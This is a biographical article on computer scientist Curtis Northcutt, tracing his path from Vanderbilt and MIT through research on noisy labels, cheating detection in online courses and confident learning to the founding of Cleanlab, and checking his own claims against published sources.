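# Curtis Northcutt: a career from noisy-label research at MIT to Cleanlab and Handshake

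## Education, degrees and fellowships in the university records

Curtis Northcutt is an American computer scientist who developed confident learning, a method for finding incorrect labels in the datasets used to train and test machine-learning systems. He grew up outside Lexington, Kentucky, and studied at Vanderbilt University and MIT. In 2021 he founded Cleanlab with Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, who also hold MIT doctorates. He was its CEO until January 2026, when the career network company Handshake bought it. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, wrote that the Cleanlab team would now lead research at Handshake AI, the part of the business that serves AI laboratories. He signed the letter as Cleanlab's CEO and did not give his title at Handshake.

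Nearly all the information about Northcutt's education comes from Vanderbilt's news pages and MIT's thesis archive, and most of it was written years before he had a company to promote. The only evidence for one fellowship and one prize is his own account.

### Labels and test sets

A label is the answer attached to an example in a dataset, such as "cat" for a picture. The people and programs that assign labels make mistakes, so large datasets often have noisy labels, meaning that some are wrong. In his master's thesis on cheating in online courses, Northcutt (2017) worked with yes-or-no labels and allowed a separate noise rate for each answer. The share of cheaters labeled honest could then differ from the share of honest students labeled cheaters. For example, a detector that accuses students only on overwhelming evidence would miss a large share of cheaters but wrongly accuse a small share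 of honest students.

Wrong labels harm training because a model learns by adjusting itself to match the labels. If enough pictures of cats are labeled "dog", training pushes the model towards calling those cats, and others like them, dogs. In his doctoral thesis, *Confident Learning for Machines and Humans* (2021), Northcutt argued that the performance of even the most sophisticated systems often depends on how they handle uncertain labels in their training data. His remedy was to have the model estimate which labels are wrong, remove them, and learn again from the rest.

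Wrong labels also do harm in testing, where it is easier to miss. A test set consists of labelled examples that researchers hold back from training and use to score the finished model. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of examples where the model's answer matches the label. Suppose that 3 labels in a test set of 100 animal pictures are wrong. A model that names every animal correctly scores 97. A second model gets 5 animals wrong, but 3 of its answers match the wrong labels, perhaps because the same people labelled its training data. It scores 98 and ranks above the model that made no errors. An error rate of 3% is realistic, since the doctoral thesis estimated that at least 3.4% of the test labels across ten of the most widely used datasets were wrong.

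### Vanderbilt

Northcutt graduated in May 2013 with a bachelor of science in computer science and mathematics, according to Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *School bestows honors on 2013 graduating seniors* (2013). He had arrived wanting to be a patent lawyer. In a Datacast podcast interview recorded in August 2022, he recalled trying every major in the engineering school before choosing computer science because it touches every other field.

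Northcutt graduated from Vanderbilt in 2013 with the Founder's Medal for the School of Engineering. Vanderbilt has given this gold medal since 1877 to the top graduating student in each of its schools. In engineering, the dean (Philippe Fauchet in 2013) chooses the medallist using both faculty recommendations and the grades of the summa cum laude graduates, of whom there were 21 that year.

In *Curtis G. Northcutt*, a short biography from 2021, Northcutt put "Valedictorian" in brackets after the medal's name. The word is fair for the School of Engineering, but too broad if taken to mean first in the whole university, because every other school at Vanderbilt had its own medallist. Northcutt's entry in Cleanlab's *The Team* does not use the word or mention Vanderbilt.

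The year before, he had won a Goldwater Scholarship, which pays up to $7,500 towards a year of undergraduate study in mathematics, the natural sciences or engineering. The Goldwater Foundation, a federally endowed agency, chose 282 scholars from 1,123 nominees in 2012, according to Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *Computer science student named 2012 Goldwater Scholar* (2012). Universities had already done much of the selecting, since Vanderbilt could nominate at most four students a year. Northcutt also held the engineering school's James Geddes Memorial Scholarship, from 2011, and the title of Kentucky Colonel, the highest civilian honour of his home state. By graduation he had been president of Tau Beta Pi, the engineering honour society, and given guest lectures in mathematics.

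### The Microsoft offer

Microsoft offered Northcutt a job after a summer internship in 2012, but he turned it down. The Vanderbilt School of Engineering covered his decision in an article published the week of commencement, *Founder’s Medal recipient chooses MIT over Microsoft*.

He gave two reasons there for choosing a doctorate over a job at Microsoft. In the job he would "help a large corporation make money", whereas with a doctorate he could work on the foundations of computer science and use the subject to improve education. He also said that without a PhD he could not become a professor, as he then hoped to, or get hired by the research divisions of Microsoft, Google and Intel. Taking the job might therefore rule out more options than it created. He dismissed the salary, saying he had learned early in life that money had no value to him and learning did.

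Nine years later, as a chief executive, Northcutt retold the story to Datacast with figures. The hiring manager had pointed out that the job paid around $150,000 a year and a doctorate would take six years, so Northcutt would lose almost a million dollars. Northcutt answered that he could always return to Microsoft afterwards, qualified for the same job and many others, and that graduate students in computer science can earn money from internships or start companies during their studies. He added that over thirty years he would be worth far more with the doctorate, even if not in dollars.

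Northcutt makes the same practical argument in both accounts, that a doctorate keeps more jobs open. He gave money no value in the earlier account, but in the later one it is among the things the longer route might bring. The 2013 article is better evidence of his motives at the time, because he had no company then and the Goldwater announcement a year earlier had already mentioned his plan to teach at a university.

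### MIT and Isaac Chuang

Northcutt says he applied to several leading computer science departments, including Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and MIT, and that all of them accepted him. He was due to start at MIT in the autumn of 2013 with a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Vanderbilt's list of graduating honours includes the fellowship, so the evidence for it does not depend on anything Northcutt wrote later.

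Northcutt's 2021 biography lists a second source of support, an MITx Digital Learning Research Fellowship. MITx is the university's programme of online courses. The biography is the only source for this fellowship, but the claim is plausible because his master's thesis used data from MITx courses. He also wrote in the biography that he had been a teaching assistant for 6.867, a graduate machine learning course with 400 students.

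MIT's archive lists Isaac Chuang as the advisor on both of Northcutt's theses. Chuang is a surprising advisor, since he is a physicist and electrical engineer whose field is quantum information. According to MIT Physics' *Isaac Chuang '90*, he earned three MIT degrees in physics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate at Stanford, and held a research post at IBM before returning to MIT in 2000. He co-wrote the textbook *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* with Michael Nielsen.

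Northcutt told Datacast that Chuang "had invented the first working quantum computer". Cleanlab, which Chuang later served as technical advisor, made nearly the same claim on its staff page. MIT Physics describes his work more narrowly. It says he used the spins of atomic nuclei in molecules to build machines of two, three, five and seven quantum bits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 instead of one or the other. These machines gave the first laboratory demonstrations of many important quantum algorithms, including Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers.

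Being first to run particular algorithms is a big, well-defined achievement. MIT's wording is safer to repeat than "invented the first quantum computer", which is a stronger claim because it requires some agreement on which machine counts as the first and gives one person the credit. The 2001 *Nature* paper on the factoring experiment has six authors.

Northcutt told Datacast that he went to Chuang, a quantum physicist, because he wanted to write a doctorate on education and AI, and Chuang cared about online education too. He noted that Chuang was also from Kentucky. He credited Chuang more than anyone else with teaching him to work by asking questions. But because he was doing machine learning in a quantum computing laboratory, he had no fellow students there to show him how to train a model.

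### The master's thesis, 2017

MIT awarded Northcutt a Master of Science (SM) in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science in 2017. His 122-page thesis is titled *Classification with noisy labels: "Multiple Account" cheating detection in Open Online Courses*.

Northcutt's research on noisy labels started from a worry about online courses. If people can get certificates by cheating, the certificates become worthless to those who earned them. Northcutt described a way of cheating with several accounts, which he called CAMEO, and wrote an algorithm to detect it. He designed the algorithm to give a lower bound, so it missed many of the cheats. He then treated its outputs as a set of noisy labels, "cheat" or "not a cheat", some of them wrong, instead of trying to improve the detector. A way to train a reliable classifier on such labels would solve the cheating problem and every other problem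 of the same form.

The second half of the thesis presents Rank Pruning, a method that estimates both noise rates and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Northcutt proved that, under ideal conditions, its expected error is the same as if the labels had all been correct. The thesis also derives what happens when those conditions fail, as they usually do with real data. In the Datacast interview, he said he realised during the cheating work that machine learning had no good answer to noisy data, and that this set his direction for the next ten years.

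The 2021 biography lists the MIT Morris Joseph Levin Masters Thesis Award. Cleanlab's staff page lists an "MIT thesis award", and Data Council's speaker biography, *Curtis Northcutt*, lists the "MIT Morris Levin Thesis Award". These add little evidence, since companies' pages about their founders and conferences' notes on speakers usually start from what the person supplied, so the claim rests on Northcutt's own biography. MIT's catalogue entry for the thesis does not mention the award, but the entry is a library record of author, advisor and abstract, so the omission does not show whether he received it.

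### The doctoral thesis, 2021

Northcutt's thesis, *Confident Learning for Machines and Humans*, is dated June 2021, nearly eight years after he was due to arrive at MIT and two years later than the hiring manager at Microsoft had allowed for. The degree is again in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. The first part of the thesis presents the theory of confident learning and a free software package that implements it, cleanlab, then applies the method to well-known test sets. People checked the errors the software flagged, and Northcutt used the results to study how much label noise it takes to change which model ranks first. He also supplied corrected test sets.

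The second part turns to people. It describes three systems meant to help someone do a task under uncertain conditions:

- The first helps with taking turns in a conversation among several people. It combines sound and video from several synchronised points of view, all of them noisy.
- The second helps a person write song lyrics, for instance by making the rhymes denser.
- The third helps students in online courses by changing the order of comments in a discussion. Ranking by upvotes favours whatever the majority already thinks, so the system mixes in a wider range of views.

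Northcutt presented uncertainty as what connects this work, arguing that in each case how well the system helps a person is linked to how well it overcomes uncertainty. The connection is a bit loose, because cleaning a dataset and writing a verse are closer to opposite ways of treating uncertainty than to two cases of one method. A wrong label has a right answer that more careful checking will usually find, but a line of a song has no single right continuation. The lyrics system makes use of that openness, which the thesis calls aleatoric uncertainty (the kind that comes from chance or variety in the thing itself and that no amount of extra data removes).

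In the biography he wrote in the same year, he described the connection more modestly, as two research aims, which were to use machine learning to augment human learning and to learn despite noise in labelled data. He conceded that the two "appear disparate" but defended the pairing by pointing out that people pick up false beliefs all the time and still learn. In 2013 he had told Vanderbilt that he wanted a doctorate in order to improve education through computer science, and of the three systems, the comment ranking is the closest to that goal.

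## Published research, from cheating in online courses to errors in test sets

Northcutt's first main paper describes the cheating detector that also appears in his master's thesis, and each later paper starts from a problem the previous one left open.

### CAMEO, 2015

On edX, the platform that carried MIT's and Harvard's online courses, anyone could open several accounts for free, and most courses had a "show answer" button that revealed the solution after an attempt. *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (Northcutt, Ho and Chuang, 2015) describes how people used both to cheat. They guessed at the questions in a "harvester" account, looked up the solutions, and entered them in a "master" account that earned the certificate. The team noticed the practice because some users were answering questions "faster than is humanly possible", as Chuang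 put it in MIT News' *Study identifies new cheating method in MOOCs* (2015).

The detector compares every pair of accounts in a course. For each question, it subtracts the time when one account clicked "show answer" from the time when the other submitted the right answer. If one person runs both accounts, nearly all these gaps are positive and many last only seconds. Room-mates working side by side also produce short gaps, but some are positive and others negative. Strangers who enrolled a month apart produce gaps in one direction, but those gaps are long.

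A pair counts as CAMEO only if it passes five filters:

- The look-up almost always comes first. Even twelve questions out of twelve are too few to pass.
- At least 90% of the gaps are shorter than five minutes.
- The master account earned a certificate and the harvester did not.
- The two accounts have shared an internet address, directly or through a chain of other accounts.
- Fewer than ten accounts share that address, which rules out classrooms and cafés.

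MIT News has the order backwards, with the harvester solving each problem just after the master.

The study covered 115 courses between 2012 and 2015. Its "1.9 million course participants" are enrolments from about 1.07 million accounts. The detector attributed 1,237 certificates, earned by 657 users, to CAMEO. That is 0.8% of all certificates in the study, and 1.3% of those in the 69 courses where it found cheating. Among people with 20 or more certificates, a quarter had cheated this way at least once.

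Northcutt, Ho and Chuang presented the count as a lower bound, since a cheat who waited ten minutes between accounts would go undetected. They had no independent record of who had cheated. In their own example, a child who guesses and clicks "show answer" while a parent answers the same questions a few minutes later would look guilty. Many flagged pairs had matching usernames, and a search of one course for copied written answers turned up the same accounts, which gives the detector some support. The abstract of the journal version, *Detecting and preventing "multiple-account" cheating in massive open online courses* (2016), also mentions a small experiment to verify the method of cheating.

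Northcutt later gave a much larger number in *Cleanlab: The History, Present, and Future*, which he wrote as chief executive. He said he had built MIT and Harvard's cheating detection system and found "tens of thousands" of certificates earned by cheating. Even 20,000 would be 16 times the published count and 13% of all the certificates in the study.

The two figures can both be true, because the published one, 1,237, is a lower bound. Northcutt's larger figure probably also counts later courses, and perhaps other kinds of cheating, since he wrote that the work validated hundreds of thousands of certificates and the study had only 155,301. But his own statement is the only source for the larger figure.

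### Rank Pruning, 2017

The next step was to train a model on the flagged accounts to recognise cheats the filters had missed. Northcutt wrote that this failed because the labels were too noisy.

*Learning with Confident Examples* (2017), by Northcutt, Tailin Wu and Chuang, addresses the general problem of learning from noisy yes-or-no labels. Wu, also at MIT, contributed equally. The paper's method, Rank Pruning, first estimates the noise rate for each answer.

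The method estimates how often each label is wrong by counting confident examples. A model trained on the noisy labels gives each example a probability of having the label "yes". The average of that probability among the examples labelled "yes" is the threshold, and any example above it counts as a confident "yes", whatever its label. If 100 examples are above the threshold and 30 of them are labelled "no", the method estimates that 30% of the true "yes" examples are mislabelled. It estimates the error rate for true "no" examples in the same way, using the examples that fall below the average probability among those labelled "no".

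The algorithm then estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong, removes that many of the least plausible examples, and retrains on the rest. Because it removes examples by rank, it depends less on the exact probabilities, which models often get wrong.

The main result comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the test, half of the ones were labeled "not a one", and half of the digits labeled "one" were other digits. A neural network trained with Rank Pruning still told ones from other digits with an error of 0.25%. Across all ten digits, the error was 0.46%. Only about a tenth of the digits are ones, so a model that always answered "no" would have an error of about 10%, but 0.25% is still a strong result. The label errors were random, as the theory assumes, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would catch cheats.

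### Confident learning, 2019–2021

Rank Pruning handles only two classes, while ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000. *Confident Learning*, which Northcutt wrote with Chuang and Lu Jiang of Google Research, extended the counting to any number of classes. They posted the paper in 2019 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

The method needs the given labels and, for each example, a model's predicted probability for each class. The model must not have trained on the example it is predicting, because a model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones. The usual way to ensure this is cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, say, four parts, training on three and predicting the fourth, then repeating until every part has predictions.

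Each class *j* then gets a threshold, *t_j*, which is the average predicted probability of class *j* among the examples labelled *j*. An example counts as a member of *j* if its predicted probability of *j* is at least *t_j*. If it meets the threshold for several classes, it counts as a member of the most probable one.

Take six images, three labelled "cat" and three labelled "dog":

| Image | Given label | p(cat) | p(dog) | Counted as |
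|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| 5 | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | not counted |
| 6 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |

The threshold for cats is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.6. For dogs it is (0.95 + 0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.85. Image 3 has the label "cat" but clears the threshold for dogs, so it counts as a dog mislabelled as a cat. Image 5 clears neither threshold. A probability of 0.7 would have been enough for a cat, but this model usually gives dogs a higher probability than that. Each class has its own threshold to adjust for such differences.

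The resulting table of counts is the "confident joint". Here it has two cats labelled "cat", one dog labelled "cat" and two dogs labelled "dog". That is one error in five images, but the table leaves out image 5. Calibration corrects this by scaling each row to the number of images with that label, so the count of dogs labelled "dog" rises from two to three. The estimate is then one wrong label in six.

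The next step is pruning, which by default removes every example whose counted class differs from its label, here image 3. Other versions use the calibrated estimate to decide how many examples to remove, then remove those with the least probable labels. All versions remove the same one of these six images. The final model trains on the remaining examples, weighted to make up for those removed. The method estimates that there were four dogs, and three remain, so each of those counts for 4/3.

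Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the method finds every label error exactly, under certain conditions. The predicted probabilities may be somewhat wrong, as long as their errors do not push examples across the thresholds. The proof also assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. A leopard image may be more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but those probabilities must be the same for every leopard image.

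Real mistakes often break this assumption, since people mislabel blurred or unusual pictures more often than clear ones. No single noise rate then describes all leopards, and the guarantee of exactness no longer holds. If people regularly label dark photographs of leopards "jaguar", a good model will learn to predict "jaguar" for dark photographs. Its predictions will match the wrong labels, so confident learning will have no basis for flagging them. The procedure still gives an estimate, but it may miss the most systematic errors.

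Confident learning did well in experiments against rival methods of the time. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. When the errors fell on relatively few pairs of classes, confident learning reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the best of seven rival methods and 57.3% for ordinary training. Its lead shrank to about two points when the errors were spread over all pairs.

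It was less precise at picking out individual errors. With 20% of the labels wrong, it found 86–88% of them, but about a third of the labels it flagged were actually correct. It also had trouble with sarcasm. In a set of Amazon reviews, it flagged the one-star rating on "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" because a simple word-based model classified the review as positive.

### Errors in test sets, 2021

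Many of the labels the method flags are correct, so it works best for choosing which labels people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used it that way on ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The three, who co-founded Cleanlab, presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

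Confident learning flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk reviewed each one, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the reviewed labels counted as wrong, ranging from 15% on MNIST to 90% on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips.

The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. It was lowest for MNIST, at 0.15%, and highest for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, at 10.1%. The paper reports "at least 6%" for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, but the exact figure is 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or 5.8%.

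Earlier versions of the paper gave 3.4% and 54%. The change from 3.4% to 3.3% comes from one dataset, Caltech-256. For the first version, the authors checked a sample of 400 of its flagged images and estimated that 2.46% of the dataset's labels were wrong. For the final version, they dropped an ambiguous class called "clutter", had people check every flagged image, and got 1.54%. The 54% matches the share of all checked items that people confirmed in the first version, where ImageNet supplied the most items. The 51% is the average of the ten datasets' own rates. The lecture slides for MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024) still give 3.4%.

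Both figures are almost certainly too low, because people checked only what the algorithm had flagged. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller therefore had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, including some the algorithm had not flagged. Labels were wrong on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others, which puts the true rate for ImageNet closer to 20%. A good part of that 20% comes from ambiguous images, since in more than half of the errors on unflagged images, a second label fitted as well as the given one.

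The title's claim that errors "destabilize" benchmarks needs qualification. Removing the errors found in ImageNet hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. The ranking changed a great deal when the authors scored the models on only the 1,428 images for which people had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels of those images to 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

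The authors' main explanation is that larger models are better at learning the habits of the people who labelled the data, including their mistakes. That is plausible, but size cannot fully explain the results, because two versions of the same ResNet-50 model, from different software libraries, came 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. The way the authors built the set may also have affected the rankings. Confident learning had proposed every new label from a ResNet-50's predictions, which could favour similar models.

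To see how noisy a test set must be before the overall ranking changes, the authors removed correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once mislabelled images made up about 9% of the set, up from 2.9%. They reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, but that evidence is weak because it rests on only 18 corrected images. People whose test data have more label errors than ImageNet could pick the worse model without knowing it.

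### Earlier work and independent tests

In his history of Cleanlab, Northcutt wrote that he and his collaborators "invented a new field" to find and fix label errors automatically in any dataset. The journal paper does not support this. In it, he and his coauthors describe "a large body of work" that one could call confident learning, and say that numerous studies had developed its principles independently.

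*Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels* takes its central assumption about noise from a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. It credits Charles Elkan (2001) and George Forman (2005) with pioneering the use of counts to estimate error rates, and Elkan and Keith Noto (2008) with introducing thresholds for two-class problems. Its reference list also includes *Identifying mislabeled training data*, a 1999 paper by Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl, so researchers were already studying label errors when Northcutt was a child.

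The paper's own claims to novelty are narrower and easier to defend. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had thoroughly analysed how to directly estimate the joint distribution of given and true labels. They proved conditions under which their estimate is exact, and they made the first automatic search for label errors in ImageNet's training images. They also released the cleanlab package so others could try the method on their own data.

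Confident learning has done less well in more recent independent tests. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) call it "a staple of the noisy label literature", but none of its versions came first in any of their 17 tests. They let each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels it missed. The table shows three datasets with real labelling mistakes. CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers, and the other two contain pictures of clothes and food.

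| Method | CIFAR-10N (9% wrong) | Clothing1M (38% wrong) | Food-101N (19% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple disagreement between model and label | 29.5% | 33.1% | 44.5% |
| Confident joint (the default) | 52.5% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| Prune by class | 37.4% | 38.4% | 44.7% |
| Prune by noise rate | 41.6% | 38.3% | 60.1% |
| Averaged margin | 23.4% | 28.4% | 35.1% |

The first row is the baseline that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out to improve on. It flags any example where the model's top prediction differs from the label, and on these datasets it missed fewer errors than the default version of confident learning. The last row is Pickler and colleagues' own method, which they recommend. It averages a model's predictions throughout training, then measures how far the given label scores below the highest-scoring alternative.

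The scoring could have been unfair to the confident joint, which sorts examples into "wrong" and "right" before it ranks them. Pickler and colleagues therefore reran the comparison, limiting both methods to the number of examples the confident joint would flag. Their method still missed fewer errors on all three datasets, although the gap on Clothing1M was only two points. The confident joint also did worse when its assumption about true classes held. In a CIFAR-10 test where the artificial errors depended only on the true class, it missed 23% of them, while the averaged margin missed 6%.

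These results do not contradict the accuracy figures in the 2021 paper, which came from retraining models on cleaned data and from comparisons with older methods. Confident learning is also still easier to apply to an existing model, since it needs only the labels and one set of predictions. The averaged margin needs a record of the model's predictions throughout training, which someone who downloads a finished model will not have.

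## Research internships and earlier startups, mostly in Northcutt's own words

As a student, Northcutt spent most of his summers in the research groups of large organisations. Internships leave few public documents, so the dates and places below come from the biography he wrote in 2021. He described most of the work itself in *The History, Present, and Future* in 2022, when he had a company to promote, and added details in the Datacast interview that year.

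| Year | Post | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | NASA Langley Research Center | Hampton, Virginia | Student research |
| 2010 | General Electric | Louisville, Kentucky | A platform for bringing in new engineers |
| 2011 | University of Notre Dame | Indiana | Measuring heart rate with a camera |
| 2012 | Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | A camera app for Windows phones |
| 2013 | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Lexington, Massachusetts | Internship before starting at MIT |
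| 2014 | Microsoft Research India | Bangalore | Cheating in online courses |
| 2016 | Facebook AI Research | New York | Biased comment rankings |
| 2017 | Amazon | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Alexa devices that fail to wake |
| 2018–2019 | Oculus Research | Redmond, Washington | Recordings of group conversations |
| 2019 | Google | New York | Speech data for "Hey Google" |

Vanderbilt School of Engineering mentioned the four earliest positions in 2013, so they are the best documented outside Northcutt's own accounts. As he describes it, none of that work involved labels. He told Datacast that he looked for practical summer jobs because he feared the number theory and algebra he was studying would never help anyone.

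His company history has photographs of him in Bangalore and at Facebook, Amazon, Oculus and Google. There is little reason to doubt that he worked at these places, but what he achieved there is much harder to establish.

### Cheating in India and comments at Facebook

Northcutt says he looked for large-scale cheating in online courses at Microsoft Research India. The published CAMEO study covers only MIT's and Harvard's courses, so it can't be used to check what he found at Microsoft.

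In the summer of 2016 he joined a group at Facebook AI Research led by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. He wrote that he "automated the correction of biased label errors" in the ranking of comments on facebook.com. He told Datacast that the upvotes and downvotes were noisy labels, and that he improved the rankings by mixing in comments with different meanings.

*Comment Ranking Diversification in Forum Discussions* (Northcutt, Leon and Chen, 2020) covers the same technique but uses another website. It studied more than 100,000 comments from the forum of a HarvardX course on Christianity. When votes favour the majority, someone who reads only the top five comments may see the same opinion five times. The paper dates from the 2017 Learning at Scale conference and led to the comment-ranking system in Northcutt's doctoral thesis.

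The method builds a new list one comment at a time. At each step it picks the comment with the highest value of

λ × *s* − (1 − λ) × *c*

Here *s* is the comment's original score, which in this study was its number of replies, and *c* is its similarity to the closest comment already on the list. The weight λ sets the balance between score and variety, from only variety at λ = 0 to only score at λ = 1.

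Suppose λ is 0.75, scores run from 0 to 1, and the top comment is already on the list. A comment that scores 0.9 but nearly repeats the top one, with a similarity of 0.9, gets 0.45. A comment that scores 0.7 but has a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.50, so it ranks higher.

Three people each judged 100 pairs of lists, comparing the top five comments under this method with the top five by replies alone, without knowing which list was which. With λ at 0.75, they chose the new list as more diverse 63% of the time and as more redundant 39% of the time. They also saw a random comment from the rest of the forum, and 68% of the time they chose the new list as the one containing something similar. With λ at 0.25, which favours variety much more strongly, their choices were close to chance. The team suggested that too much variety brings in comments that are off-topic or hard to follow.

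This evidence is thin because the good results come from only 25 trials per person, and the three people agreed only slightly more than chance. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this low agreement is expected, since most trials used the setting that made no difference.

The paper supports part of what Northcutt says about Facebook. He and his coauthors thanked Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook AI Research for her mentorship and for suggesting the technique. But they described the problem as majority bias and did not mention label errors. They ended by encouraging large platforms, including Facebook, to consider diversifying their rankings. That request would be odd if Facebook had already diversified its rankings, although researchers cannot always disclose what a company does internally.

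### Wake words and group conversations

At Amazon in 2017, Northcutt worked on measuring how often an Alexa device fails to wake when someone says "Alexa". He told Datacast that the labels were incomplete and that he used cleanlab's algorithms to estimate the error rate. The problem suits Rank Pruning, the method he published that year, because a missed "Alexa" is a "yes" mislabeled as "no". Northcutt later wrote that the work helped Amazon measure and improve the rate. The method can measure it, but he gave no figure for the improvement.

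Northcutt says he used cleanlab to clean noisy datasets at Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality business. The main published result from this period is *EgoCom* (Northcutt, Zha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 34 people talking in groups while wearing glasses that captured video and stereo sound from each person's point of view. It has 38.5 hours of recordings and 240,000 transcribed words, each with its time and speaker. The dataset also led to the turn-taking system in his doctoral thesis.

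The team tried two uses for several views of the same conversation. In one, fairly simple statistical models predicted turn-taking to within 5% of human performance. In the other, the team ran Google's speech recognition on each person's recording and combined the results, which improved the transcript of the whole conversation by 79% over using one person's recording. Some of that gain probably comes from the weak baseline, because a microphone on one person's head picks up everyone else less clearly.

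EgoCom is good evidence that Northcutt did substantial work on multi-person recordings, since he published it with three coauthors in a leading journal. It is weaker evidence for his statement about cleaning labels, because the abstract describes the transcripts as "ground-truth", meaning correct, and does not mention label errors. Other researchers have since used EgoCom to develop turn-taking models, and larger collections now exist. *Seeing Conversations* (2026) introduced 68.9 hours of first-person video for the related task of identifying who is talking with the camera wearer.

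At Google in 2019, Northcutt added cleanlab to the company's code base and cleaned training data for the models that detect "Hey Google" and "OK Google". He wrote that this covered millions of samples in more than 50 languages, too many for even hundreds of employees to check by hand. He told Datacast more specifically that cleanlab went into the speech team's "third-party codebase", which suggests that it was stored with other software from outside Google. His research link with the company is clear because Lu Jiang, a Google researcher, coauthored the confident learning paper with him, but Northcutt is the only source for the wake-word work.

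### What the accounts can support

Northcutt's recollections are fairly good evidence for the order of events. He encountered noisy labels in the cheating data, built a method to handle them, and then tried it on speech and other data at a series of companies. The dates of his papers fit that order.

Northcutt's accounts are less reliable on motive. He told Datacast that he had spent ten years organising his life around turning his doctoral research into a company. But in 2013 he told Vanderbilt that he wanted to be a professor, and he said in the Datacast interview that Amazon had decided on his project before finding him a manager. He probably saw some of the plan only in hindsight. Elsewhere he gives a more modest motive that is easier to believe. He says noisy labels had blocked his work on education and he wanted to solve the problem.

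Northcutt's accounts do not show how much difference he made at each company. The large numbers in them, such as billions of Facebook comments and hundreds of millions of Alexa users, measure the scale of the companies' products. He does not give the error rates before and after his work or describe what the rest of his team was doing, and a reader would need both to judge his contribution as an intern.

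### The first release of cleanlab, 2017

Northcutt released the first version of cleanlab as open-source software in 2017, "not purely for altruistic reasons". He had presented the early theory at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, and people doubted that a few lines of code could find label errors in images, text, audio and tables. He published the code so they could try it. He admits he "found a ton of bugs at first" and needed several more versions to make it reliable.

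The doubts are plausible, but the wording he attributes to the sceptics sounds like a later description of the product. The paper he presented at UAI covered yes-or-no labels, and he did not post the version for many classes until 2019. He announced the package in a blog post in November 2019, two years after its first release.

Releasing the code was a sensible answer to the sceptics, because anyone could run it on their own data and look at the labels it flagged instead of relying on a proof that holds only under its assumptions. Northcutt told Datacast that tens of thousands of people were using cleanlab within six months, including some at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He gave no download figures, and he had taken the method to two of those companies as an intern.

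He also credits quantum computing with inspiring the theory. Noise in a quantum computer can flip bits, and he and Chuang came to see a wrong label as information that noise had changed in a similar way. If they could estimate how often each label was changed into each of the others, they could work backwards towards the correct ones. In the confident learning paper, he also acknowledged a debt to earlier noisy-label research. The two accounts are compatible, since an analogy can lead someone to an assumption that others have already published.

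### Cheap machines for deep learning

Training neural networks takes graphics processors (GPUs). After a friend told Northcutt that another group ran its experiments on machines with several GPUs, he built his own for $7,000. He says he and his collaborators spent $30,000 on cloud computing for their first papers, enough for four such machines.

In February 2019 he began publishing instructions on his machine learning blog, L7. Later posts compared GPUs and explained how to double training speed by rearranging them inside the machine. In April 2020 he put the cost of the best four-GPU machine at $7,000 instead of $11,000.

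Northcutt told Datacast that the blog drew hundreds of thousands of readers and that many universities used it to build machines. The notes to Practical AI's *building a deep learning workstation*, a podcast episode about a presenter's own machine, list his posts as a reference, which is at least some independent evidence of the blog's use.

### Knowledge AI and ChipBrain

Northcutt's first startup was Knowledge AI, a Boston company that wanted to use AI to improve education. It approached him in 2018 or 2019, while he was a student, and he worked on a recommendation engine and a way of teaching vocabulary. ChipBrain, his next company, told investors that he had been Knowledge AI's Chief AI Scientist since April 2019. He liked Knowledge AI's mission but wanted to found his own company using his doctoral research.

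He started ChipBrain in June 2020 with Lisa Vo, a Harvard computer science graduate. Vo was CEO and Northcutt was chief technology officer, and each held 21.8% of the votes. Glasswing's *ChipBrain*, a profile on the venture capital firm's jobs site, also names John Fanning, a former CEO of Napster, as a co-founder and backer. The company was developing an assistant for salespeople that would follow a call, track the customer's emotions and suggest what to say next.

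Northcutt wrote that he used cleanlab to improve the labels in ChipBrain's large emotion dataset, and that the company then trained one of the most accurate emotion detectors in the world. He gave no test score to support the accuracy claim. Emotion is a hard case for confident learning, which assumes that every example has one true label. Two people can hear the same sentence and reasonably disagree about whether the speaker is annoyed or tired.

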